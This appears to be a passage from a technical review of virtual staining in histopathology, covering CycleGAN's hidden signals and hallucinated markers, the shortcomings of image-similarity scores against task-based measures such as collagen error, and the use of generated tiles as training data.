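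*Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* also measured realism and correctness separately. Three pathologists compared 500 pairs of HER2 tiles, each showing a real tile beside a virtual one from the finished model, without labels. They picked the virtual tile as the real one in 63.6% of the pairs, but found the staining pattern consistent in only 67.6%. Consistency was no better for tumours scored 3+ (65.8%), whose strong staining should be the easiest to recognise.

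### Information hidden in the image

CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss should discourage such errors but can't rule them out. It requires the second generator to rebuild the input from the virtual stain, but the first generator can encode the information needed in a form that viewers can't see.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) showed that a CycleGAN can hide details of one image in another. The model was trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps, and it turned a photograph into a map and then back into a photograph. In one example, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots returned in the rebuilt photograph. When the researchers boosted the map's contrast, they found that areas that looked uniform contained faint, fine-grained variation, which held the missing detail.

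The hidden signal was fragile. Random changes of about three brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, altered the rebuilt photograph about as much as larger changes did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to a mismatch between the two kinds of image. Many photographs fit one map, but the loss requires the network to recover the exact photograph, so the network has to store the extra information where the discriminator will not detect it.

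The same mismatch exists between stains. *Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* (2021) used kidney tissue from ten patients who had had a tumour removed, sampled as far from the tumour as possible. Its networks translated images between PAS and two antibody stains, CD68 for macrophages and CD34 for the lining of blood vessels.

One network turned a real CD68 image into a virtual PAS image, and a second network turned that back into CD68. The macrophages reappeared in their original places, although PAS doesn't specifically mark them. When the researchers added weak random noise to the virtual PAS image before converting it back, the tissue structure stayed the same, but the macrophages appeared in other plausible places. Different noise of the same strength gave different positions, and stronger noise gave more variation. The same happened with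 the blood vessel marker. The virtual PAS image had carried the positions of the markers in an invisible signal.

This matters because a hospital would start from a real PAS slide, which contains no such signal. The network that generates the CD68 image was trained partly on virtual PAS images that encoded where the macrophages were. On a real slide, it has only the weak clues in the tissue. Vasiljević writes in her doctoral thesis, *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Histopathology* (2022), that because PAS lacks specific information about macrophages, "the model is free to invent them".

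It also means that an accurate round trip is poor evidence for a CycleGAN's virtual stain.

### When plausible images fail

If hidden signals and misplaced markers are invisible, developers can't choose between networks by looking at their output. Vasiljević, Nisar and colleagues tested this on kidney slides with five stains in *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer* (2022). They began with software that outlines glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. It reached F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.91 when trained and tested on real slides of each stain.

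They then trained CycleGANs that differed only in the normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal values. They tried six versions of the layer and a variant without it, and trained each variant three times. If a virtual PAS image is as good as a real one, software trained on real PAS slides should find the glomeruli in it. The table gives the scores from Vasiljević's thesis, leaving out batch normalisation because its images often looked wrong. The images from all the other variants looked plausible.

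| Normalisation | Jones H&E to PAS | CD68 to PAS | PAS to Sirius Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Group, 32 groups | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Group, 16 groups | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Group, 8 groups | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Layer | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Real slides of the target stain | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The design choice hardly mattered for the first pair of stains, which both show general tissue structure. For the others, one small design change made the difference between a usable result and a useless one, and the images looked fine either way. Repeating the same training could also make that difference. With eight groups, the best of three runs from PAS to Sirius Red scored 0.776 and the worst 0.034. Scores also rose and fell sharply during a single training run, while the images still looked fine.

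Oh and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification. Many networks satisfy the training loss equally well, and training produces one of them without favoring the correct one.

Vasiljević considered whether the outlining software caused the problem, for instance by relying on some irrelevant detail of real slides. But in one case, the performance of every copy she tested collapsed at the same stage of the CycleGAN's training, which suggests the images were the cause. A separate model that had learned the pixel patterns of real slides also rated the virtual slides as different.

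The study is strong evidence that a plausible appearance doesn't predict how software will perform on an image, but weaker evidence about diagnosis. Software can fail because of a faint pattern that no pathologist would notice, so an image that scores badly may still show the glomeruli correctly. Some errors, however, were of a kind that matters clinically. The networks without a normalisation layer often invented features when translating to or from the CD68 and CD34 stains, and these matched the surrounding texture so well that an untrained eye could easily miss them.

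Whether such an error matters depends on what the image is used for. Vasiljević's thesis discusses several cases, worked through with the pathologist Friedrich Feuerhake. A virtual CD34 stain made from PAS may be good enough for counting the larger blood vessels, but it would be misleading for measuring capillary density, since PAS doesn't always colour capillaries. Counting glomeruli should also work, but judging their finer parts for a diagnosis might not.

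### Unfamiliar slides

A network may also be used on tissue that differs from its training slides. Huang and colleagues write that such differences can come from changes in how a laboratory prepares or images the tissue, new or faulty optical equipment, different storage conditions, or the tissue itself. When they trained a network on too few slides, it left out a large share of the nuclei in new slides.

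The same stain can differ greatly between laboratories. The software that scored 0.91 on PAS slides from Hanover scored 0.18 on PAS slides from a Spanish health service. Vasiljević trained CycleGANs to recolour the Spanish slides in the Hanover style, and the score rose to between 0.22 and 0.53, depending on the normalisation layer. Recolouring did not make the two laboratories' slides equivalent, though part of the gap comes from the tissue, since the Spanish slides were small biopsies with many scarred glomeruli.

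Virtual staining can fail on familiar slides as well as unfamiliar ones. Oh and colleagues took a paired network that computes H&E images from laser measurements of unstained prostate tissue and changed one thing at a time. They added noise to the input, removed half of the laser measurements, stopped training early, switched to CycleGAN, shifted the test images away from the training data, and altered the images deliberately to mislead the network. Every change made the output less like the real stain, but the unfamiliar images lowered the average only slightly, and few of their tiles failed. Some familiar tiles also failed, because the input was ambiguous or the network had learned the wrong rule.

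A laboratory that excluded unfamiliar slides would therefore discard many that the network handles well and keep some familiar ones that it gets wrong. The experiment concerned H&E, where the input shows most of the structure, so unfamiliar slides may do more harm when a network has to infer a protein.

### What developers do about it

Paired training is the most direct remedy, because the real stain shows which cells should be brown, but good pairs are hard to get. Most H&E-to-IHC pairs come from neighbouring sections, and *PGVMS* (2026) points out that matching tiles from two sections may contain different normal and tumour cells. The loss then penalises the network for staining a cell correctly if the neighbouring section has a different cell in that place. Restaining the same section avoids this problem but can tear the tissue, as described above.

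A second group of methods protects the tissue's structure. *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025) reviews several, including losses that compare the structure of input and output, extra networks that outline the anatomy, and training that concentrates on regions that matter for diagnosis, such as tumours or glomeruli. These make it harder for a network to move or delete a gland, but do little to stop it from giving a correctly placed gland the wrong colour.

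Pathology-aware losses address the colour. An early version, described by Bai and colleagues, used an additional network to check that pathological features survived the translation from H&E to Ki67, a marker of cell division. *Cross-channel Perception Learning for H&E-to-IHC Virtual Staining* (2025) splits a HER2 image into its blue part, mainly nuclei, and its brown part, mainly membranes. A network pretrained on pathology slides then compares each part with the real stain, and another loss term compares the strength and distribution of the colour. *Ensuring accurate stain reproduction in deep generative networks for virtual immunohistochemistry* adds a comparison with the real stain halfway round the CycleGAN loop, so that a good reconstruction can no longer mask a wrong stain. This improved the overlap between virtual and real staining for both antibodies tested, but it needs matching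 real stains, which CycleGAN was designed to do without.

Boyd, Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Region-guided CycleGANs for Stain Transfer in Whole Slide Images*, train on unpaired images but mark some regions, such as metastatic cells revealed by an antibody stain, and use a discriminator to check those regions specifically. Their method beat earlier ones on two datasets, but it helps only with the kinds of object that someone has marked.

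Remedies can also work against each other. *PRINTER* (2025) describes a conflict between preserving the tissue and learning the staining pattern, which the HER2 experiments in *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* illustrate. ASP, which compares its output with both the H&E image and the real stain, preserved the H&E structure best, scoring 0.61 against 0.35 for the study's own model. But its images looked least like HER2 stains, with an FID of 102 against 33. Adding a pixel loss to the study's own model meant that connective tissue went missing less often, but it raised the FID from 34 to 50.

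All of these methods act during training, so they can't supply information that the source image lacks. Oh and colleagues compared networks on seven staining tasks and found that the networks with fewer hallucinations did not always produce hallucinations that were easier to detect.

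## How the preservation of features is measured

To compare networks, developers need to measure how closely a virtual stain matches the real one. Most papers report some combination of four scores that computer scientists developed for ordinary images.

| Score | What it compares | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Each pixel with the pixel in the same place | Higher |
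| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows in the same place | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual similarity) | A pretrained network's responses to the two images | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Two whole collections of images | Lower |

### What the scores compute

PSNR depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between matching pixels:

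PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( MAX / √MSE )

MAX is the highest possible brightness, usually 255. Halving the squared error raises PSNR by about 3 decibels.

SSIM slides a small window over both images and multiplies three factors:

brightness = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure = (σ* + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the real and virtual windows, and σ and σ′ measure how much the brightness varies within each. The term σ* is the covariance, which is high when the same pixels are light and dark in both windows. The constants C prevent division by zero. Two identical images score 1.

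LPIPS feeds both images into a neural network trained on photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike.

FID also uses a network trained on photographs, which converts every image into a list of numbers. *Fourier Transform Infrared microspectroscopy-based super-resolution virtual staining of unlabeled tissues* (2026), which computes H&E images from infrared measurements, gives the formula:

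FID = ‖μ_R − μ_V‖² + Tr( Σ_R + Σ_V − 2(Σ_R Σ_V)^½ )

The vectors μ_R and μ_V are the average lists for the real and virtual collections. The matrices Σ_R and Σ_V describe how the numbers vary within each collection, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID never compares a virtual tile with the real stain of the same tissue, so developers can use it on unpaired images. *IMPLICITSTAINER* (2025) says the field relies on such scores partly because staining accuracy cannot be measured directly without pairs.

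### A shifted nucleus and a missing one

Suppose a network produces an H&E tile 1,024 pixels wide that is perfect except that everything is shifted 10 pixels to the left. If the nuclei are 24 pixels wide, cover a fifth of the tile and are 100 brightness levels darker than their surroundings, only about half of each nucleus overlaps its real position, and the tile's PSNR is about 15 decibels.

A second network gets every position right but replaces one dividing cell, 40 pixels across, with ordinary pink tissue. The mistake affects about 0.15% of the pixels, and the PSNR is about 36 decibels, far better than the first tile's. Yet a pathologist would read the first tile correctly and could give the tumour too low a grade from the second. In practice, virtual tiles already have many small errors, and losing the dividing cell would lower a score of 23 decibels only to about 22.8.

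SSIM has the same problem with shifts because it also compares windows in fixed positions. A shift has little effect on FID, but FID averages over thousands of tiles, so one missing cell hardly changes it either.

This may explain some contradictory results. In the HER2 experiments of *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining*, the study's own model had by far the best FID (33, against 67 and 102) but the worst SSIM (0.43, against 0.51 for both others) and the worst PSNR. The researchers argue that washing and restaining had moved the tissue slightly, so SSIM and PSNR penalised sharp detail that was correct but slightly misplaced. One of the competing models produced smoother images and was penalised less. This explanation is plausible, but the pathologists judged only the researchers' own model, so their verdicts can't show that FID ranked the three models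 correctly.

*Clinical Feasibility of Label-Free Digital Staining Using Mid-Infrared Microscopy at Subcellular Resolution* (2026) notes that alignment strongly affects SSIM and PSNR, particularly at 40-fold magnification. Two groups with equally good networks could therefore report different scores because one aligned its slides better.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reasons

Blurring the reference image can raise a virtual stain's score. *PGVMS* describes an experiment in which the virtual stains' PSNR and SSIM rose as stronger filters removed more fine detail from the reference IHC images. A blurred reference has fewer sharp edges for the virtual stain to match.

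Empty glass also raises SSIM scores. Saleem and colleagues, who developed HistDiT, point out that a mostly white tile has nearly the right average brightness whatever the cells look like. If the average brightness is 200 in a window of the real image and 220 in the matching window of the virtual one, SSIM's brightness factor is still above 0.99. They therefore report the structure factor separately, as the Structural Correlation Metric (SCM).

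On the BCI collection, HistDiT had an SCM of 0.540, against 0.494 for the best competitor that Saleem and colleagues measured. Two other published models had a higher SSIM than HistDiT, and they attribute such differences to the flaw in SSIM. But they give no SCM for either model, so this explanation is untested. SCM also does not measure staining. A version of HistDiT without UNI's summary of the tissue had a higher SCM (0.560) than the full model, although it often washed out strong HER2 staining.

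*USIGAN* (2025) reports that models with similar SSIM on weakly paired images can differ greatly in how well their staining correlates with the real pathology.

### Measuring collagen instead

In *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (August 2026), Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues compared the usual scores with the error in a measurement that matters to doctors. They trained networks to turn H&E images of liver into Sirius Red images. Sirius Red binds to collagen, and the share of the tissue it colours, called the collagen proportionate area, is the standard measure of liver scarring.

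The slides came from 35 mice. Surgeons had tied off the bile duct in some of them, which scars the liver over the following weeks, and had performed the same operation without the tying on the others. The laboratory stained one section of each liver with H&E and a non-neighbouring one with Sirius Red. Thirty mice supplied about 200,000 training tiles in each stain, and the other five were used for testing.

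The two sections don't match cell by cell, but they should contain about the same amount of collagen. Siddiqui and colleagues used a program trained on real Sirius Red slides to outline collagen in both the real and the virtual slides. The collagen error is the average absolute difference between the fractions of the real and virtual sections that collagen covers. For example, if collagen covers 10% of a real section and 12% of the virtual one, the error for that pair is 0.02.

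Siddiqui and colleagues tested six unpaired methods. CycleGAN and CycleDiffusion are described earlier. DCLGAN adds a contrastive loss to CycleGAN, and UVCGAN puts a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image, in the middle of the generator. UNIT and MUNIT pass both stains through a shared internal representation, and MUNIT also separates the content of the tissue from the style of the stain. They trained each method at three sizes (about 10, 50 and 100 million adjustable settings) and on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, for 54 configurations in total.

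The collagen error ranged from 0.008 to 0.171. The usual scores hardly varied among the networks that had trained properly, for example among the three CycleGANs trained on all the data.

| CycleGAN size | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Collagen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.339 | 0.039 | 210 | 0.049 |
| Medium | 0.334 | 0.038 | 202 | 0.008 |
| Large | 0.342 | 0.038 | 201 | 0.085 |

The large network scored better than the medium one on both SSIM and FID, but its collagen error was ten times as large. With an error of 0.085, a liver that is 10% collagen could be measured as 1.5% or 18.5%. A large DCLGAN had the best FID and SSIM in the study, but its collagen error was 0.039, nearly five times the lowest.

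Siddiqui and colleagues also ranked all 54 configurations by each score and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.82 | | |
| FID | 0.60 | 0.49 | |
| Collagen error | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

These moderate correlations probably overstate how useful the scores are for choosing a network. Eight of the 54 configurations were GANs that failed or degraded in training, and they did badly on almost every measure, which raises the correlations. A low SSIM or a high FID can identify a broken network, but developers mostly have to choose between working ones.

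Larger networks and more data didn't reliably reduce the error either. The small UNIT had its lowest error with half the data, and the medium CycleDiffusion had a lower error with a quarter of the data (0.035) than with all of it (0.082).

### How far the liver result goes

Small differences between configurations mean little because there were only five test mice and the error varied widely between them. The small CycleGAN in the table, for example, had a collagen error of 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.042 between animals. Siddiqui and colleagues say that an unusually low error may be due to chance. They also chose the best configurations by their error on those same five mice, which tends to make the chosen ones look better than they are, and each of the 54 results comes from a single training run. The error of 0.008 is therefore probably too optimistic. Their more general finding,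 that configurations with similar image scores can have very different collagen errors, is more reliable because it rests on many comparisons.

The study covers one species, one laboratory and one way of causing scars, and human fatty liver disease may scar the liver differently. None of the test mice had the most advanced scarring, because the two sections from the only candidate could not be aligned. Since the real sections were not adjacent, part of every error may come from a real difference in collagen between them.

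The researchers checked the result with three readers, two outside liver specialists and a co-author. The readers saw 45 Sirius Red tiles, 15 of them real, 15 from the configuration with the lowest collagen error and 15 from the one with the highest, a small CycleDiffusion trained on a quarter of the data. They identified 38% of the best configuration's tiles as generated and 62% of the worst's. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the worst was distinguishable from real tissue, but 62% is only 28 of 45 judgments, and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

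The readers then saw 30 H&E tiles, each with a virtual tile from both configurations, and rated from 1 to 4 how plausible the collagen was for that tissue. All three preferred the better configuration, with average ratings of 2.7, 3.2 and 3.7 against 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7. The configurations were labeled A and B throughout, so a reader's early opinion of one could have influenced later ratings, but the gap is large. When the readers had seen the worst configuration's tiles alone, they took more than a third of them for real, but they rated its collagen poorly once they could compare it with the H&E.

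### Ten networks, one slide

A doctor can't tell from an average error which slides are wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tested whether disagreement between networks could serve as a warning. They trained the best configuration of each method ten times from different random starting points and measured how much the ten outputs differed at each pixel. If the training data determine the answer, the ten networks should agree.

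The five GAN methods disagreed by similar amounts, typically around 13 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour channel. CycleDiffusion's networks agreed more closely on most tiles, but their level of agreement varied more from tile to tile.

The researchers did not have the true error of each tile, so they used the round-trip error to test whether disagreement predicted mistakes. The round-trip error is how much an H&E tile changes when a network translates it into Sirius Red and back. The table gives the correlation between disagreement and this error over 9,365 tiles, first for the raw values and then for their ranks.

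| Method | Collagen error | Correlation of values | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.008 | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| DCLGAN | 0.028 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| UVCGAN | 0.035 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| UNIT | 0.037 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| MUNIT | 0.043 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| CycleDiffusion | 0.051 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

For the GANs, the correlation between disagreement and error almost vanishes when computed on ranks instead of values, because a few extreme tiles with both high disagreement and high error account for most of the correlation in values. Within a single tile, disagreement was an even poorer guide to which pixels were wrong, with average rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.17. Disagreement might therefore identify a few very bad tiles, but it can't show that the others are accurate.

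Round-trip error is also a weak substitute for the truth, since a CycleGAN can hide the information it needs to rebuild the input, as in the aerial photographs and kidney slides. Disagreement between networks can miss errors too, because ten networks trained on the same slides can all learn the same mistake. MUNIT had the opposite problem. Its networks disagreed most among the GANs, but its collagen error was the most stable across sizes and amounts of data. Siddiqui and colleagues think its networks chose different shades for the same collagen. They recommend reporting image quality, task error and disagreement together, since each misses problems that the others detect.

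### Scores built for pathology

Khan, Koivukoski and colleagues (2023) had already found problems with the usual scores. In *The effect of neural network architecture on virtual H&E staining*, they used three versions of pix2pix to compute H&E images from ordinary photographs of unstained mouse prostate. When they mapped SSIM across whole slides, many of the highest scores were in edge tiles with hardly any tissue, so they left those tiles out of the main comparison. The densest network had the highest average SSIM, at 0.746 against 0.725 and 0.720, and also made fewer visible errors. But they report that the scores didn't always match what they saw under magnification.

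They then used a program to outline nuclei in 135 large tiles. The numbers of nuclei in the virtual and real tiles correlated at 0.91 to 0.95, depending on the network, but the positions of the nuclei matched much less well. The networks reproduced round nuclei in the gland lining well but often missed or distorted long, thin ones in the connective tissue. A count can be right even if a network loses some nuclei and adds about as many false ones, so these networks might be good enough for estimating how crowded a tissue is but not for examining particular cells.

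For IHC, the obvious check is whether the brown stain is in the right place. *Structural Cycle GAN for Virtual Immunohistochemistry Staining* proposes comparing the number of positive cells in the virtual and real images and how much those cells overlap, after finding that a lower FID didn't always mean a better stain. Kataria, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Virtual Immunohistochemistry*, automated a similar check. Software separates the brown from the blue and measures how well the brown pixels in the two images overlap, so nobody has to mark cells by hand.

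Across sixteen models, FID, PSNR and SSIM correlated poorly with both this overlap and pathologists' assessments. Paired models did best, including pyramid pix2pix, whose images Klöckner's team had found highly blurred. The models also performed worse on whole slides, a drop that tests on selected tiles had not revealed. The method requires the real and virtual images to line up, so a small shift can still lower the score of a correct stain.

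Wang, Tweel and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training*, tried to fix the general-purpose score instead. Their measure, PaPIS, works much like LPIPS, but its network learned to outline and classify cell nuclei rather than recognise objects in photographs. PaPIS splits the network's responses into smooth variation and fine detail, compares each part between the two images, and adds up the results.

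The researchers tested PaPIS on 206 tiles from one pair of slides, with virtual H&E from a CycleGAN. Some tiles had a high SSIM because their colour was uniform, but a low PaPIS score because the cells were badly arranged. Others, in which the nuclei were well preserved and only the fine texture differed, scored higher on PaPIS than on SSIM. The researchers also added PaPIS to the CycleGAN's training loss and judged from sample images that cell shapes and positions improved.

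This shows that PaPIS differs from SSIM, but not that PaPIS is right when they differ. No pathologist rated the tiles, which Wang, Tweel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also set the weights on its fine-detail features at random, so the weights don't reflect which differences would matter to a diagnosis. A network trained on nuclei may be of little use for judging collagen or HER2. A score also becomes a less independent test once developers train on it, because the generator may learn to score better without producing a better stain.

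### Telling real from virtual

Many studies ask experts to pick out the virtual images and treat failure to do so as a sign of quality. Saleem and colleagues tested HistDiT this way. Immunologists at Cancer Research Malaysia saw real and virtual HER2 tiles alongside the matching H&E, and could not consistently tell the real tiles from the virtual ones.

Saleem and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, how many images they saw or how often they were right. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the images were indistinguishable or the test was too small to show a difference. An expert who could spot 65% of virtual images would get about 13 out of 20 right, but someone guessing would do at least as well 13% of the time. The paper's introduction calls the experts pathologists, while the description of the test calls them immunologists. Nobody scored HER2, which Saleem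 and colleagues leave to later studies with certified pathologists. They still conclude that HistDiT can preserve the "diagnostic integrity" that clinical decisions require.

Asking experts to tell virtual stains from real ones cannot show that features are preserved, however many images the test includes. If a network gave a HER2-positive tumour a perfectly realistic negative stain, the expert would have no reason to call it virtual, and the patient could miss out on a suitable drug. Showing the H&E image alongside the stain helps when the feature is visible in H&E, as collagen was in the liver study. It helps much less with HER2, because pathologists can't read HER2 status from H&E.

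DGR's 52% result has the same limit. In the HER2 experiments, three pathologists usually took the virtual tile for the real one, but they found the staining consistent in only about two-thirds of pairs. They rated the virtual tile as the better-quality image in just 22.6% of pairs, so their judgments of authenticity and image quality also differed.

An expert can also recognize a virtual stain by differences that don't affect diagnosis. Khan and colleagues found that their virtual slides lacked the specks of debris that hematoxylin sometimes leaves on real ones. A pathologist who noticed this could identify every virtual slide and still diagnose them all correctly.

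### What a task-based measure needs

A task-based measure runs the same procedure on the real and virtual slides and compares the results. The procedure has to work well on real slides. For example, programs that outline collagen reach a Dice overlap of 0.83 to 0.94 on Sirius Red, according to studies that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. The procedure also has to work on virtual slides, where a faint pattern that no pathologist would notice can cause errors. In the PAINT experiments, Ma and colleagues counted all nuclei on the original H&E so that mistakes in outlining nuclei on generated images wouldn't distort the percentage of positive cells.

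The result also needs baselines. Staining a second section with the real stain would show how much the measurement varies without a network, and a program that predicts the measurement directly from the source image would show whether the virtual stain adds anything. Siddiqui and colleagues compared their networks with one another but not with either baseline, so it is unclear how close an error of 0.008 is to the best possible, or whether a simpler program could have measured the collagen from H&E.

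Task-based tests can reveal failures that image scores don't make clear. *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* used virtual IHC images to predict breast cancer markers and measured the AUC, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guessing. Images from some older models scored below 0.5, so reversing the predictions would have made them more accurate. The researchers think these models consistently coloured negative areas or left positive ones pale. The models also had worse FID scores, but a laboratory can't tell from a high FID that the results are reversed.

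The main weakness of such a measure is that it covers only the feature it was built for. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the total collagen on each slide, so a network could put the right amount in the wrong places and show no error. Pathologists also look at where scars lie, for example whether they form bands across the liver. Developers can add measures for the bands and any other feature they think of, but a biopsy sometimes reveals something nobody was looking for, such as a small tumour in tissue removed to check for inflammation. If the network drew that tumour as healthy tissue, the collagen score could stay the same.

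## Virtual stains as training images for other software

People who disagree about the other uses of virtual stains mostly accept them as training images, because nobody diagnoses a patient from these images and a developer can test the finished software on real slides. How much the generated images help depends on how many real images the developer already has and whether the generated ones are labeled correctly.

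### Why developers run short of examples

A program learns to outline nuclei from tiles on which someone has already outlined them. In *PathDiff*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that fully annotating 1,000 slides would take pathologists about 40,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. Rough labels take far less time. In *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow*, Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 hours to mark the tumour area on their slides of pancreatic tumours, but estimated that labelling every tile would have taken more than 7,100 hours.

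Some diseases are also rare. Xu and colleagues started with 1,221 slides from 677 operations at Johns Hopkins Hospital, covering seven types of pancreatic tumour. Of these, 932 passed their quality checks. Few hospitals could collect that many slides, and privacy rules make it hard to pool slides from several hospitals. Software trained on one hospital's slides may fail at another, like the program that found glomeruli well on slides from Hanover but badly on slides from Spain.

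Generators can learn from unlabelled slides. In *PixCell*, Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025) trained one on 69,184 H&E slides. They propose using it to make up for the shortage of annotated images and to share data without exposing patients.

### Restaining, recolouring and inventing tissue

Suppose a hospital has a program that finds glomeruli on PAS kidney slides, trained on a pathologist's outlines, and wants to find them on slides stained for CD68, a macrophage marker. The developer can translate the annotated PAS tiles into virtual CD68 tiles, keep the outlines, and train a new program. The developer can also keep the PAS program and translate each new CD68 slide into virtual PAS before running it. Neither approach requires anyone to outline glomeruli on CD68 slides. The program trained on virtual CD68 tiles can read real CD68 slides directly, while the PAS program needs a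 virtual stain for every new CD68 slide.

In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) tested translation into virtual PAS on kidney tissue from ten patients, with four for training, two for tuning and four for testing. The table shows F1 scores for finding glomeruli on whole test slides.

| Stain of the new slide | Standard CycleGAN | DSA-CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Sirius Red | 0.86 | 0.87 |
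| Jones H&E | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CD34 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| CD68 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The virtual PAS images looked realistic for all four stains. Nisar and colleagues blame the lower scores for the two antibody stains on the invisible signal that a CycleGAN hides in its output. Their remedy is an additional loss:

DSM = (1/K) · Σ W(pₖ, p′ₖ)

Each of the K filters in a PAS-trained program responds more or less strongly to an image. For filter k, pₖ is the distribution of its average responses to real PAS images, and p′ₖ is the same distribution for virtual images. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. The loss helped most on CD68 but still left a large gap between the antibody stains and the others.

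Translation can also copy another laboratory's colours without changing the stain. *Deep learning-based transformation of the H&E stain into special stains* (2020), the preprint of de Haan's kidney study, describes using CycleGANs to vary the shade of the H&E training images. The researchers considered CycleGAN good enough for that, but they had rejected it for making the special stains that pathologists would read because of its errors.

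A generator can also create a tissue image to fit a mask, which then serves as the image's label. PathDiff, a model by Bhosale and colleagues, accepts a mask, a written description, or both. Public collections pair images with masks or descriptions but not both, so each training example comes from one kind of collection, chosen at random, and the missing input stays blank.

### The label has to stay true

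A training example consists of an image x and a label y. Translation replaces x with a new image, G(x), but keeps y. All three uses depend on y still being correct for G(x).

Suppose a pathologist has marked 200 lymphocytes on a set of H&E tiles, and a developer uses a neural network to recolour the tiles to match another hospital's. The network erases 30 of the lymphocytes and draws 30 new ones elsewhere. The tiles still look right and still show 200 lymphocytes, but 30 marks now point to ordinary connective tissue. Another 30 visible lymphocytes have no mark, so training treats them as something else. If the developer also tested on these tiles, a program that found all 200 visible lymphocytes would be scored as having 170 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 30 misses. Its F1 score would be 0.85, and a program could score higher only by learning the network's mistakes.

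A label stays correct only if the structure it marks stays in place. In the kidney experiment that added invisible noise to virtual PAS images, the macrophages moved but the tissue structure did not. Adding noise is therefore an easy way to make varied training images for finding glomeruli, whose outlines remain correct in every version, but marks on individual macrophages would be wrong. Nisar and colleagues likewise rejected two CycleGAN variants designed for large changes of shape, because moving the tissue would make the outlines wrong.

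Labels can be wrong even on real images. Xu and colleagues describe a rare pancreatic cancer, undifferentiated carcinoma with osteoclast-like giant cells, that a pathologist can diagnose only if two features are present. Many parts of such a tumour show one or neither, so a diagnosis that is correct for the whole slide is wrong for many of its tiles. A generator trained on those tiles will produce images labelled as this cancer that don't show it. Xu and colleagues therefore used a pretrained pathology network to discard tiles that didn't match the diagnosis. They also excluded any slide on which fewer than half of the tiles in the marked area matched.

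They then adjusted the generator's output. Their generator, a GAN, turns random numbers into an internal description w₀ of the image it will draw. They replaced w₀ with:

w = m + ψ · (w₀ − m)

Here m is the average description for that type of tumour, and ψ was 0.5, so every image moved halfway towards the average. Two pathologists, one of whom had no part in building the model, rated the adjusted images higher for quality and for how well they represented the tumour type, but the images scored lower on measures of variety. Typical images are more likely to match their label, but a program trained on them learns less about unusual tumours.

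Bhosale and colleagues tested how well PathDiff's images match their labels. They took a program trained on real slides, ran it on the generated images, and compared its outlines with the masks. The Dice overlap was 0.74 on PanNuke (19 tissue types), 0.79 on CoNIC (colon tissue) and 0.65 on MoNuSAC (four organs). A program of the same design scored 0.78, 0.79 and 0.71 on real test images. The generated images therefore seem to match their labels almost as well as real ones do, though a program's results on generated images are themselves uncertain. Vasiljević and colleagues warn that translated images can mislead both when tested with a pretrained model and when inspected by eye.

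### How much generated images add

Bhosale and colleagues trained a program to outline and classify nuclei and tested it only on real images. The table gives its Dice scores after training on real images, on PathDiff's images, and on equal numbers of each.

| Collection | Real only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanNuke | 0.783 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| CoNIC | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| MoNuSAC | 0.709 | 0.667 | 0.722 |

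Training on generated images alone gave worse results than training on real ones, and training on both gave the best. On PanNuke, Bhosale and colleagues then added increasing numbers of generated images to the same real ones. Performance rose until there were about 2.5 generated images for each real one, or nearly 16,000 images, and then levelled off.

One would expect a plateau, because a generator can only rearrange what it learned from its training images. (The data processing inequality sets a similar limit on virtual stains.) PathDiff had also learned from about 100,000 captioned pathology images, so it could add something that the labelled collections lacked. The other generators' results fit this explanation. SDM, which learned only from images with masks, raised the PanNuke score by 0.006. ControlNet, which had also learned from the captioned images, raised it by 0.026, and PathDiff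 raised it by 0.033. On MoNuSAC, the program did worse when trained with added images from SDM or ControlNet than when trained on real images alone.

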